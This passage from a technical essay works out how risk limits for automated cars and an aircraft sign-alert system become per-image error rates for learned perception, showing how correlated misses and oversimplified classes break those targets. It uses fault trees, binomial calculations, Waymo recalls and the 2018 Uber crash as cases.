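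A rough check suggests that k is far below 1. With ten decisions an hour and a miss rate of 0.01%, a car would cause a death every 1,000 hours if every miss were fatal. Koopman and Widen report that robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each when they wrote. At 20 miles per hour, a million miles take 50,000 hours, so at that rate each company's cars would have killed at least 50 people. The actual number of deaths was far lower, so either the robotaxis' perception was far better than "excellent" or, as seems more likely, a single wrong decision rarely causes a death.

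The calculation also assumes that perception has only one chance per decision. If errors were independent, a detector that misses a person in 0.1% of images would miss the same person in three images only once in a billion encounters. Independence is unrealistic, though, because many of the errors are systematic. If the detector never recognises one person in 10,000, the miss rate cannot fall below 10⁻⁴ however many images the camera takes.

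The model also leaves out any help from the rest of the vehicle. Lala notes that it describes a single sensor, whereas automated vehicles usually carry several. He expects combining sensors to work well for detecting objects but less well for classifying them, the step that relies most on machine learning.

Other simplifications make the permitted rate too high. Lala allots the whole human death rate to misses, leaving nothing for bad planning, failed brakes or false positives. The target is only to match human drivers. Lala also attributes every human-caused death to faulty perception, and points out that the machine's target becomes harder to meet if faulty perception caused only some of them.

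Suppose instead that misses may use a tenth of the limit, that there are 100 decisions an hour, that one unprotected miss in 1,000 kills, and that other safeguards catch nine misses in ten. The permitted miss rate becomes

5.5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (100 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in about 180,000. That is a hundred times more lenient than Lala's figure for ideal conditions, and still 18 times stricter than the better end of his "excellent" range. All four inputs are guesses, however, and changing each by a factor of ten could move the answer by a factor of 10,000. The calculation gives a sense of scale, but it can't supply a requirement that a supplier has to meet.

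### Dividing the limit with a fault tree

Engineers can replace some of the guesses with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harmful event and works down through its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their rates add if the events are rare. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

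A hypothetical shuttle has a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Its designers put an OR gate at the top of the fault tree and divide the limit as follows.

| Cause of a fatal accident | Permitted deaths per hour |
|---|---|
| Perception misses a person in the shuttle's path | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Perception reports an obstacle that isn't there, and the shuttle brakes hard | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Planning software chooses an unsafe path | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
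| Brakes, steering or computer fail | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reserve for causes that nobody has listed | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The designers chose these shares, which the mathematics does not determine. They gave misses half the limit because they expected misses to be the most expensive errors to reduce. They can move risk between branches as long as the total stays within the limit.

Below the first branch sits an AND gate. Say that a person steps into the shuttle's path once in 100 hours, and that a collision kills one time in ten. If perception misses the person throughout the encounter with probability p, then

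0.01 × 0.1 × p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or one encounter in 20,000. The shuttle has a camera and a laser scanner, either of which can trigger the brakes, so perception fails only if both miss. If the scanner misses 1% of people, the camera may miss 0.5%. That sounds achievable, though it is a rate per encounter that engineers still have to convert into a rate per image.

Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates can understate the risk, because one cause can disable both. If heavy rain blinds both sensors in one encounter in 1,000, they miss together at a rate of at least 10⁻³, which is 20 times the limit, even if each meets its own requirement. A fault tree therefore needs a separate branch for shared causes.

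Fault trees suit components that either work or have failed. A box labelled "detector misses person" leaves out the speed, the distance and the number of consecutive misses, which determine whether the misses cause harm.

### Adding up hazardous misperceptions

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) includes the driving situation in the risk calculation. Its unit is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a situation where a wrong move would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would lead the car to make that move. In one example, the detector of a car waiting to turn left misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames (single sensor readings), so the car turns into the vehicle's path.

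The safety analysts list such patterns and define them so that none overlap. The probability of a crash caused by misperception is then at most

r + Σ eᵢ · mᵢ · cᵢ.

For each pattern i, eᵢ is how often the situation occurs, mᵢ is the probability that the dangerous errors occur in it, and cᵢ is the probability that they end in a crash. The term r bounds the crashes that fall outside the list. Because miss rates vary with rain, darkness or crowding, Salay and colleagues split mᵢ into a weighted sum over such conditions. When developers retrain the detector, they must remeasure its error rates, but the list and the situation frequencies normally stay the same.

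The weakest term is r, since it covers whatever nobody thought of. Salay and colleagues suggest building the list from a typology by the US road safety agency, whose scenarios account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for r, but it is a share of crashes and r has to be a probability, so a developer must still multiply it by a crash rate. The figure also comes from reported crashes by human drivers. An automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do, for example by braking for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, and such crashes could make up a much larger share than 0.6%. Salay and colleagues leave r open in their own case study.

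In the case study, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a learned detector that finds objects in laser scanner data ten times a second. At 40 km/h, the car moves 1.11 metres between frames. If it meets a stopped car at every intersection, and intersections are 500 metres apart, the probability of this situation is 1.11/500, or 0.0022, per frame. A crash requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames: nine in a row before the tracking software stops tracking it, then five more without braking. Salay and colleagues used measured single-frame miss rates to calculate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ for this sequence of misses, and cautiously assumed that it always ends in a crash.

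Nearly 90% of that 10⁻⁴ comes from crowded scenes, which make up only about 4% of the data. The detector did slightly better in them than elsewhere, missing the car ahead in 4.5% of frames against 5.2%. But the researchers had only 67 crowded frames to test on, so to allow for chance they had to assume a miss rate of up to 11%. The requirement of 14 misses enormously magnifies the effect of using 11% instead of 4.5%. More test frames might have lowered the total without any change to the detector. The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is wrong for unusual-looking cars.

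In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the same template to a camera-based detector. They sorted driving conditions into ten clusters, excluded two in which the detector was unreliable, and computed the three factors for the other eight.

| Factor | Salay and colleagues | Salvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Situation occurs, per frame | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
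| Dangerous misperception, given the situation | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.23185 |
| Crash, given both | 1 | 1 |
| Product: crashes per frame | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same per hour, at ten frames a second | 0.008 | 18 |

The results differ by a factor of 2,300, and differences between the detectors account for little of that gap. Salvi and colleagues describe the same tracking software, which loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, but they counted misses on single frames, so a stopped car that the camera misses for a tenth of a second counts as a crash. Taken literally, their figure of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ means a crash at almost one in four stopped cars. It may well be correct as an upper bound, but it is far too loose to justify putting a car on the road. They leave the acceptable value to the user and the final judgment to a human safety expert.

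The 2021 result of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ also can't be compared directly with the European figure of 10⁻⁷, because it counts crashes per frame rather than per hour. At 36,000 frames an hour, it allows one crash in about 126 hours from a single type of situation. Not every crash is fatal, but no plausible adjustment for that would close a gap this large. The method does help developers see which factor to improve. They could test more crowded scenes, simulate how often 14 misses end in a crash, or route the car away from busy roads if its detector is weak there.

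### When risk moves to someone else

All these calculations count every death equally, so a vehicle can meet its limit while some people become less safe. SAE Update (2023), a magazine for vehicle engineers, described a hypothetical in which US road deaths fell by half, to about 20,000 a year, but every victim was a pedestrian. The European definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to an overall level for occupants and other road users, would not by itself rule out such an outcome.

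Perception can cause such a shift without anyone intending it. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of pedestrians, and a detector misses 5.5% of that group and 0.5% of everyone else. Its average miss rate is 1%, which may be within the specified limit, but it is eleven times as likely to miss someone in that group. Koopman and Widen name children, people with restricted mobility, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing among the groups that might bear extra risk.

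There is a serious argument for deploying automated vehicles as soon as they would reduce total deaths, because people die in every year of delay whom the technology could have saved. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Refusing to deploy them would mean accepting 900 additional deaths. The objection is that pedestrians would bear a new risk while most of the benefit went to people in cars. A 2020 ethics report for the EU, which they also discuss, supports the objection, stating that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. It also recommends that automated vehicles adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

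A safety target can include a limit for each group of road users as well as for the total. In an invented example, human drivers kill 400 occupants and 100 pedestrians per billion hours. An automated fleet kills 100 occupants and 150 pedestrians, so the total falls from 500 to 250. The fleet meets any total limit of 250 or more, but it fails a limit of 100 pedestrian deaths. Its developers would have to cut pedestrian deaths by a third before release, perhaps with a better detector or lower speeds near crossings. A total limit is still useful, because group limits set at the human drivers' levels would permit a fleet that doesn't reduce deaths at all.

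Setting a limit for each group requires data on that group, for both the human baseline and the detector. When there is little data, as with the 67 crowded frames, the bound becomes so loose that even a good detector may fail. Because people belong to many groups at once, a rule that protected every possible group could never be verified. Regulators or developers would have to name a manageable number of groups before testing starts and collect enough images of each, including groups that rarely appear in ordinary traffic recordings.

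## From a risk limit to an error rate per image

In the shuttle's fault tree, the camera may miss a person in at most 0.5% of encounters. But developers train and test a detector on single images, so someone has to convert the limit per encounter into a limit per image. Pai works through such a conversion for an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs.

### Twelve images of a No Entry sign

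At an airport, No Entry signs mark areas that aircraft must not enter, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and a deep neural network reports whether it detects a sign in each image of the video. If the network detects a sign in at least six of twelve successive images, in any order, a confirmation rule treats the sign as real and the system alerts the crew. The full system can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

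The number twelve depends on the aircraft's speed. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection, which is enough for twelve images if the detector processes roughly ten per second. At half the speed, more than seven seconds remain, so twelve images is the worst case.

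The risk limit is based on aviation's severity scale. The safety assessment classes a malfunction of the alert as minor, meaning it would at most slightly reduce the safety margin or slightly increase the crew's workload. US guidance for small aeroplanes allows a minor failure condition a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an average flight is assumed to pass two No Entry signs. The paper states this limit per taxi operation, but it works as a limit per sign. On a route with four signs, the same allotment would leave only 10⁻⁴ for each.

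This limit is lenient because the pilot is still the main safeguard and the alert only helps a distracted crew. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* shows that the development rigour a similar sign classifier needs depends on its role. If it announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge, it needs only level D, the least demanding of aviation's four levels for functions that affect safety. It needs level C if it can also order emergency stops, and level A or B if there is no pilot. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) uses two dissimilar networks instead of one to meet level C.

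The derivation also assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that no data are corrupted on the way to the network, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign.

### The binomial calculation

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image, and suppose that the twelve images are independent trials with the same p. The system misses the sign if at least seven of the twelve answers are misses, since fewer than six detections then remain. The probability of this is

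P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve.

With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. If p rises to about 0.124, the total reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Pai turns these results into ten requirements, several of which restate one another. The system must miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, and the confirmation rule must require six detections out of twelve. The network's true error rate must be at most 0.124 per image. Nobody can measure that rate exactly, so Pai sets a stricter limit of 0.1 on the miss rate measured in testing. The network must therefore report the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one, which is a recall of at least 0.9.

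Another requirement on the list is harder to defend. It sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for the twelve images, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. If this limit applied to every approach, a detector could miss the sign in two images but not in three. Even if errors were independent across images, a detector with a miss rate of exactly 10% would have three or more misses in about one approach in nine. The figure makes sense as a warning level for an average over many approaches, but not as a limit on each one.

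An earlier analysis of the same braking system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), required only five detections and allowed a much higher miss rate, 19% of images. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues gave little justification for using a Poisson distribution, which usually serves as an approximation for rare events, although they acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. With their values, the binomial formula gives a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing the sign, twice Pai's limit. Most of the gap between 12.4% and 19% comes from the lower detection threshold, since the binomial formula permits a miss rate of about 17% when five detections are required.

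Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which equated a missed sign with a loss of the alert function. An alert can fail to appear while the alerting system and the cockpit warning system are both working normally. For a learned component, this case matters most, and it needs a separate entry in the tree.

### Why one miss in ten can be enough

Lala's calculation for cars permitted one miss in 18 million decisions. This one permits one in eight, a rate about 2.3 million times as high.

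A factor of about 3,600 comes from the risk limits. Lala starts from 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per decision and Pai from 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed alerts per sign, and a missed alert is far less serious than a death. The remaining factor of about 620 arises because Lala's car has to be right each time, while Pai's aircraft gets twelve images and needs to be right in six. Neither figure is a general standard for detectors.

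The confirmation rule makes the result extremely sensitive to p. The term for seven misses dominates the sum, so the probability of missing the sign grows roughly with the seventh power of p. Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% makes a missed sign about 100 times less likely. In the stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues, raising the miss rate from the 6.7% assumed for ordinary scenes to the 11% assumed for crowded ones made the 14 misses that cause a crash about 180 times more likely.

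If the limit for missed signs were a million times stricter, roughly the step from a minor to a catastrophic failure condition, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 12.4% to 1.6%. A millionfold gain in safety from an eightfold improvement in the detector is implausible. Almost all of the calculated gain comes from multiplying the miss probabilities of separate images, which is valid only if the misses are independent.

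### When misses come together

Some misses do last for only one image. In an example from the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), a network rates part of an image as 83% likely to be a pedestrian, but only 26% likely in the next, almost identical image. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) covers misses of this kind, in which a detector loses an object in one frame but finds it in the frames before and after. A confirmation rule handles these well, since one miss among twelve images does not change the result.

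Other misses persist because the cause, such as a faded sign, is still there a tenth of a second later. Salay and colleagues suggest that engineers choose the formula according to the cause. If rain makes a laser scanner misjudge a car's position, they would treat the errors in successive frames as independent. If the cause is how the car's surface reflects the laser, the error will recur in every frame.

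The following table shows the consequences for detectors that all miss the sign in 10% of images on average. Each has a recall of 0.9 and would pass Pai's test on single images. They differ only in how the misses are distributed.

| How the misses are distributed | Share of signs missed | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across all images | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| In pairs: two successive images always give the same answer | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 6 |
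| By sign: half of the signs have a 20% miss rate, the other half 0% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10 |
| By sign: 1% are never seen, the rest have a 9.1% miss rate | 1 × 10⁻² | 50 |
| By approach: all twelve images give the same answer | 0.1 | 500 |

In the last row, which is an extreme case, the twelve images are really one image repeated. The confirmation rule achieves nothing there, because the detector misses the whole sign as often as it misses a single image of it. But even the quite mild dependence in the second row breaks the limit by a factor of six. Some dependence is to be expected, since the aircraft moves only a metre and a half between images at full taxiing speed, and the detector very likely often gives the same answer for neighbouring images.

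The row with the unseen signs seems to describe the most realistic danger. Suppose 1% of signs, at a few airports, have an old design that never appeared in the training data, and the system misses all of them. If it misses 9.1% of the other signs, the average miss rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091, which is still 10%. To stay within the limit, developers would have to keep the share of unfamiliar signs below about one in 6,700, even if the detector missed the others in only 10% of images. A share of that size adds about 0.015 percentage points to the miss rate per image, too little to notice in a test of recall.

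The risk depends heavily on whether the miss rate varies between signs or within one approach. The formula assumes the same p for all twelve images, although a sign is harder to see from further away. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) models a camera used to detect other aircraft, whose probability of detection depends strongly on distance because a remote aircraft covers fewer pixels. Suppose the sign detector misses 20% of the six most distant images and none of the six nearer ones. The average is still 10%, but there can never be more than six misses, so the system never overlooks a sign. If the detector instead misses 20% of the images of some signs and none of the images of others, for example at night and by day, the system exceeds the limit tenfold.

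At full speed, the twelve images that count show the sign from 85 to about 66 metres away, the only distances from which the alert would come in time. A test set with many close-up pictures will give a higher recall than the system achieves at those distances.

Some direct evidence of persistent misses comes from road vehicles. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a dark, distant car that a laser-based detector missed for three successive time steps and then found again. If tracking software started with a 99.9% probability that the car exists and assumed independent misses, each with a probability of 5%, its estimate would fall to 11% after the three misses. If the software allowed for a car to be undetectable for a while, the estimate would be 87.5%.

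Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that allows for persistent misses and tested it on ten recorded scenes. Allowing for these misses improved a standard score for tracking accuracy only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. They point out that their tracker already accounted for cars hidden behind other objects, which may have left few unexplained misses. The small gain is weak evidence that persistent misses are unimportant for the sign detector, because the ten scenes contained only 281 vehicles, too few to reveal a problem that affects one object in several thousand.

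### Specifying and verifying

Pai concedes that the images are not independent, since they come from one camera looking at one scene. But Pai uses the binomial model to specify the requirements, not to verify that the system meets them, so developers must test the finished system on real, correlated sequences. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between the ideal, where every answer is right, and the worst case, where every answer is wrong, and concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour meet the limit "by construction".

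Distinguishing between specifying and verifying is reasonable, because the people who train the network need a target they can measure every day, and 10% is a sensible one. But meeting the requirements guarantees meeting the limit only if the misses are independent. A detector that fails to detect 1% of signs in any image falls between the ideal and the worst case, and it satisfies the recall requirement while exceeding the limit fiftyfold. A recall of 0.9 is also not strictly necessary. A detector that missed the sign in 40% of the six distant images and in none of the nearer ones would have a recall of only 0.8 but would still detect every sign.

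The safety argument therefore depends on the first requirement on Pai's list, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Developers have to test it directly, by running recordings of whole approaches through both the detector and the confirmation rule and counting the signs that the system fails to confirm. Twelve images of one sign count as one trial. A hundred approaches to the same sign may not count for much more, because they show little about signs of another design or at other airports. The paper's minimum of 26,393 independent test images applies to the error rate per image, so it does not determine how many approaches are needed.

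Engineers can already write requirements on sequences precisely enough for a computer to process. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a tool that translates restricted English into formal logic. An industrial partner supplied 21 requirements, 19 of them probabilistic, for a perception system that combines learned and conventional sensors during taxiing, take-off and landing. The tool could express them all, though it took about 30 hours of discussion to confirm that the translations meant what the partner intended. The partner then analysed the formulas against a probabilistic model of its system. Such an analysis will give the same optimistic answer as the binomial sum if the model treats successive misses as independent.

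### What the confirmation threshold costs

The derivation covers only approaches in which there is a sign to detect, so it leaves out false positives. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. In the fault tree, a missed sign and a falsely confirmed one are two forms of the same malfunction and share one budget, but the derivation gives all of it to misses. Giving half to false confirmations would lower the permitted miss rate only from 12.4% to about 11.1%, again assuming independence. Keeping false confirmations within their half is the harder problem.

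A strict confirmation rule is needed because of false positives. If the only aim were to avoid missing signs, a single detection out of twelve could trigger the alert, and with independent misses at 10% the system would miss one sign in 10¹². *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) uses a similar filter for video, discarding any object that appears in fewer than five consecutive frames as a probable false positive. The filter also discards real objects that the detector picks up only briefly.

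To put numbers on the trade-off, suppose that the network also reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, and that an aircraft taxis for ten minutes per flight, or about 500 separate windows of twelve images. The 5% and the ten minutes are invented, and the calculation treats all errors as independent.

| Detections required out of 12 | Signs missed, at a 10% miss rate per image | Highest miss rate per image within the limit | False alerts |
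|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 23% | About one per flight |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | One in 11 flights |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | One in 180 flights |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% | One in 4,000 flights |
| 8 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 5% | One in 120,000 flights |

Each additional detection required makes a missed sign roughly ten times more likely and a false alert between 10 and 30 times less likely. The limit for all malfunctions of the alert together is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one in 250 four-hour flights. False alerts alone would exceed this limit if six detections were required, but would be well within it if seven were. With seven, however, a detector with a 10% miss rate would overlook more than twice as many signs as the limit allows. No threshold makes this detector acceptable, so its developers would have to reduce one of the two error rates per image without raising the other.

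False positives can also persist. In Motro and Ghosh's work, a detector reported a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles as vehicles over several time steps. When their tracker allowed for false detections that stay in one place, its accuracy score rose from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the simpler one. Modelling persistent misses improved the score far less.

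Using more images also tends to help less than the binomial formula would suggest. *TRIM* (2026) tested a learned monitor that uses an object detector's internal activity to detect signs of failure. When the monitor had to catch 95% of failures, its false alarm rate was 83% with one frame and 77% with eight. Independent evidence from eight frames should have cut false alarms far more. The monitor does a different job from a confirmation rule, so the figures don't apply directly to runway signs, but they suggest that successive frames mostly repeat the same information.

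At an airport, the obvious source of persistent false positives is another sign that resembles a No Entry sign. Pai's assumptions exclude such signs. If the network misread one beside a taxiway in every image, the system would confirm it at any threshold, even twelve out of twelve, and alert every crew that taxied past.

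## How oversimplified models violate safety goals despite good scores

A sign detector that misses the same 1% of signs every time can pass a test of average recall and still exceed its risk limit fiftyfold. Persistent errors like this often come from oversimplification, where the model treats situations as alike even though the safety goal requires the system to distinguish them.

Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities show that such errors can coexist with good averages. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the company's own data from 170 million driverless miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Yet between February 2024 and July 2026 Waymo filed at least six safety recalls, each for a specific kind of situation that its cars handled wrongly: a truck towed at an angle,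 a utility pole, gates and chains, stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

### Which simplifications are dangerous

Every model simplifies, and this is not a defect in itself. A pedestrian detector should give the same answer whether a person wears a red coat or a blue one, and ignoring the colour helps it detect people in coats it has never seen. Simple rules often generalise better than complicated ones because they are less able to fit chance patterns in the training data.

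A little notation shows where it becomes one. Let h(x) be everything that perception reports about a situation x, and let A(x) be the set of actions that the safety goal permits in that situation. If h(x₁) = h(x₂), software that relies only on this report must act in the same way in both situations. That is bound to violate the goal in one of them if

A(x₁) ∩ A(x₂) = ∅,

which means that no single action is permitted in both. Better planning software can't repair this, because the information it would need is gone. If the two sets overlap, the simplification does no harm as long as the car chooses an action from the overlap, such as braking for pedestrians and cyclists alike.

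Two safety goals together sometimes require a distinction that neither requires alone. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) discusses an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser sensor cannot tell the two apart. A car with only that sensor could protect pedestrians by stopping for everything, but Ferreira and colleagues consider this too conservative. It would also conflict with the goal of avoiding unnecessary hard braking in fast traffic.

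### Missing and overly broad classes

Developers choose a detector's class list before training, and the detector can only output classes from that list. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, researchers trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images whose class list does not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot classify it correctly. The car will probably brake if the network labels the dog as a pedestrian, but not if it labels the dog as road surface. A test score based on the same class list does not show whether the list is adequate.

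A category can also be too broad. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers pulled over in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the filing that US rules require for a recall, covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
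- Perception gave the pole a low damage score, presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The system had in effect grouped the pole with objects a car can touch without much harm, which violated the goal of not hitting fixed objects. The error was in perception, and the map did not correct for it.

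The safety blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) says the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It also questions how the low damage score got through peer review, simulation and road tests. The list of conditions suggests that it got through because, on most roads, the map or a neighbouring object would have kept the car away from a pole even if the score was wrong. Many miles without hitting a pole were therefore weak evidence that the damage score for poles was right.

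Collisions with gates and chains are harder to assign to a single cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to them, without saying which. The perception system may have had no suitable category for a chain across a driveway, or it may have detected the chain but the planning software misjudged it. Waymo had already identified the problem when the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in May 2024, but the completed software update did not reach the whole fleet until late December.

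### Shortcuts and the simplest cue

A detector with a suitable class list can still rely on shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data without causing it. If nearly all the pedestrians in a training set are on marked crossings, a detector can reduce its loss by reacting to the painted stripes. Such a detector will do well on test images from the same streets but fail when someone crosses elsewhere. The National Academies call reliance on such correlations a pervasive risk of statistical learning.

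Training also tends to favour the cue that is easiest to learn, even when a more reliable one is available. Researchers call this simplicity bias. A toy model with two weights shows how it can arise.

Let y be +1 if an image contains a pedestrian and −1 if it doesn't. The stripes are a strong cue with the value x₁ = 3y, and the shape of a body is a weak cue with the value x₂ = 0.3y. The model computes the score

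s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and reports a pedestrian if s is positive. Both weights start at zero. Under a standard loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), each training step changes the weights in proportion to yx₁ and yx₂, which are 3 and 0.3 in every training image. As a result, w₁ is always ten times w₂. For a pedestrian away from a crossing, x₁ is −3 and x₂ is 0.3, so the score is

s = 10w₂ · (−3) + w₂ · 0.3 = −29.7w₂.

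Since w₂ is positive, the score is negative and the model misses every such pedestrian. It makes no errors on the training images, but a rule that used only body shape would also make none.

Another million images in which stripes and pedestrians occur together would leave the ratio of the weights at ten to one. Images with only one of the two, such as people away from crossings or crossings without people, would change the ratio, but slowly. If these images make up 1% of the training set, the model is 99% accurate almost immediately. By a rough calculation, it then needs more than a hundred times as much training to start getting the exceptions right. A developer who stops when the loss levels off would release a model that relies on the stripes. Real networks have far more weights and are not linear, so these figures do not carry over, but they also tend to learn strong cues first.

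Clothing can create the same problem. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used when people are wearing winter clothes. They suggest that detecting faces might work better than detecting whole bodies, since faces change less with the season. This deliberate simplification might well help with coats, but a detector that relied on faces alone would miss people with their backs to the car.

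If developers anticipate a shortcut, they can design the training data to disrupt it. For safety-critical systems, the National Academies also want a guarantee that everything the model has learned has a causal basis. Methods for learning causal relationships often need controlled interventions in the data that may be difficult to arrange. The Academies list preventing shortcuts, or at least detecting them, as an open research problem.

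### Assumptions about what an object will do

Software that predicts movement can also treat different situations as the same. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the car to supervise the automated driving system, which was still under development. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted her.

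| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
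| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It then relied on assumptions about each class, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, says that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

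The software thus treated a woman walking into the car's path like a stationary object beside it or a cyclist in the next lane. Driving on is safe in those two cases, but not when someone is crossing. The system violated the goal of not hitting a pedestrian it could have avoided. Both perception and path prediction were at fault. Even with the wrong classes, a record of her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing. The car was about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and by a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits for automatic braking.

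Other safeguards failed too. When the system recognised the emergency, it was designed to delay braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. Uber's system had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the operator was watching a television show on her phone. Earlier crashes had not revealed the problem. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test vehicles had had in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test vehicle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. It reported that, in a simulation using the crash data, the new version correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But the simulation tested several changes together, and only on the crash that had prompted much of the work.

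Waymo's prediction software failed in a similar way on 11 December 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and a Waymo car ran into it at low relative speed. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions violated the safety goal of not hitting a vehicle ahead. Waymo describes such combinations of vehicles as exceptionally rare, and they may well be, but any Waymo car that came up behind this one was likely to make the same error. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

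The school bus recall shows that an update can introduce an oversimplification. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until children have crossed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or began to stop for such buses but then drove on too early, violating the goal of staying stopped until the lights went off. The software also contains rules that keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and it then sometimes treated the car as being in the bus's way. It failed to distinguish a bus waiting for children from one waiting for the car to move. The fault lay in prediction and planning, since the cars had responded to the bus correctly at first.

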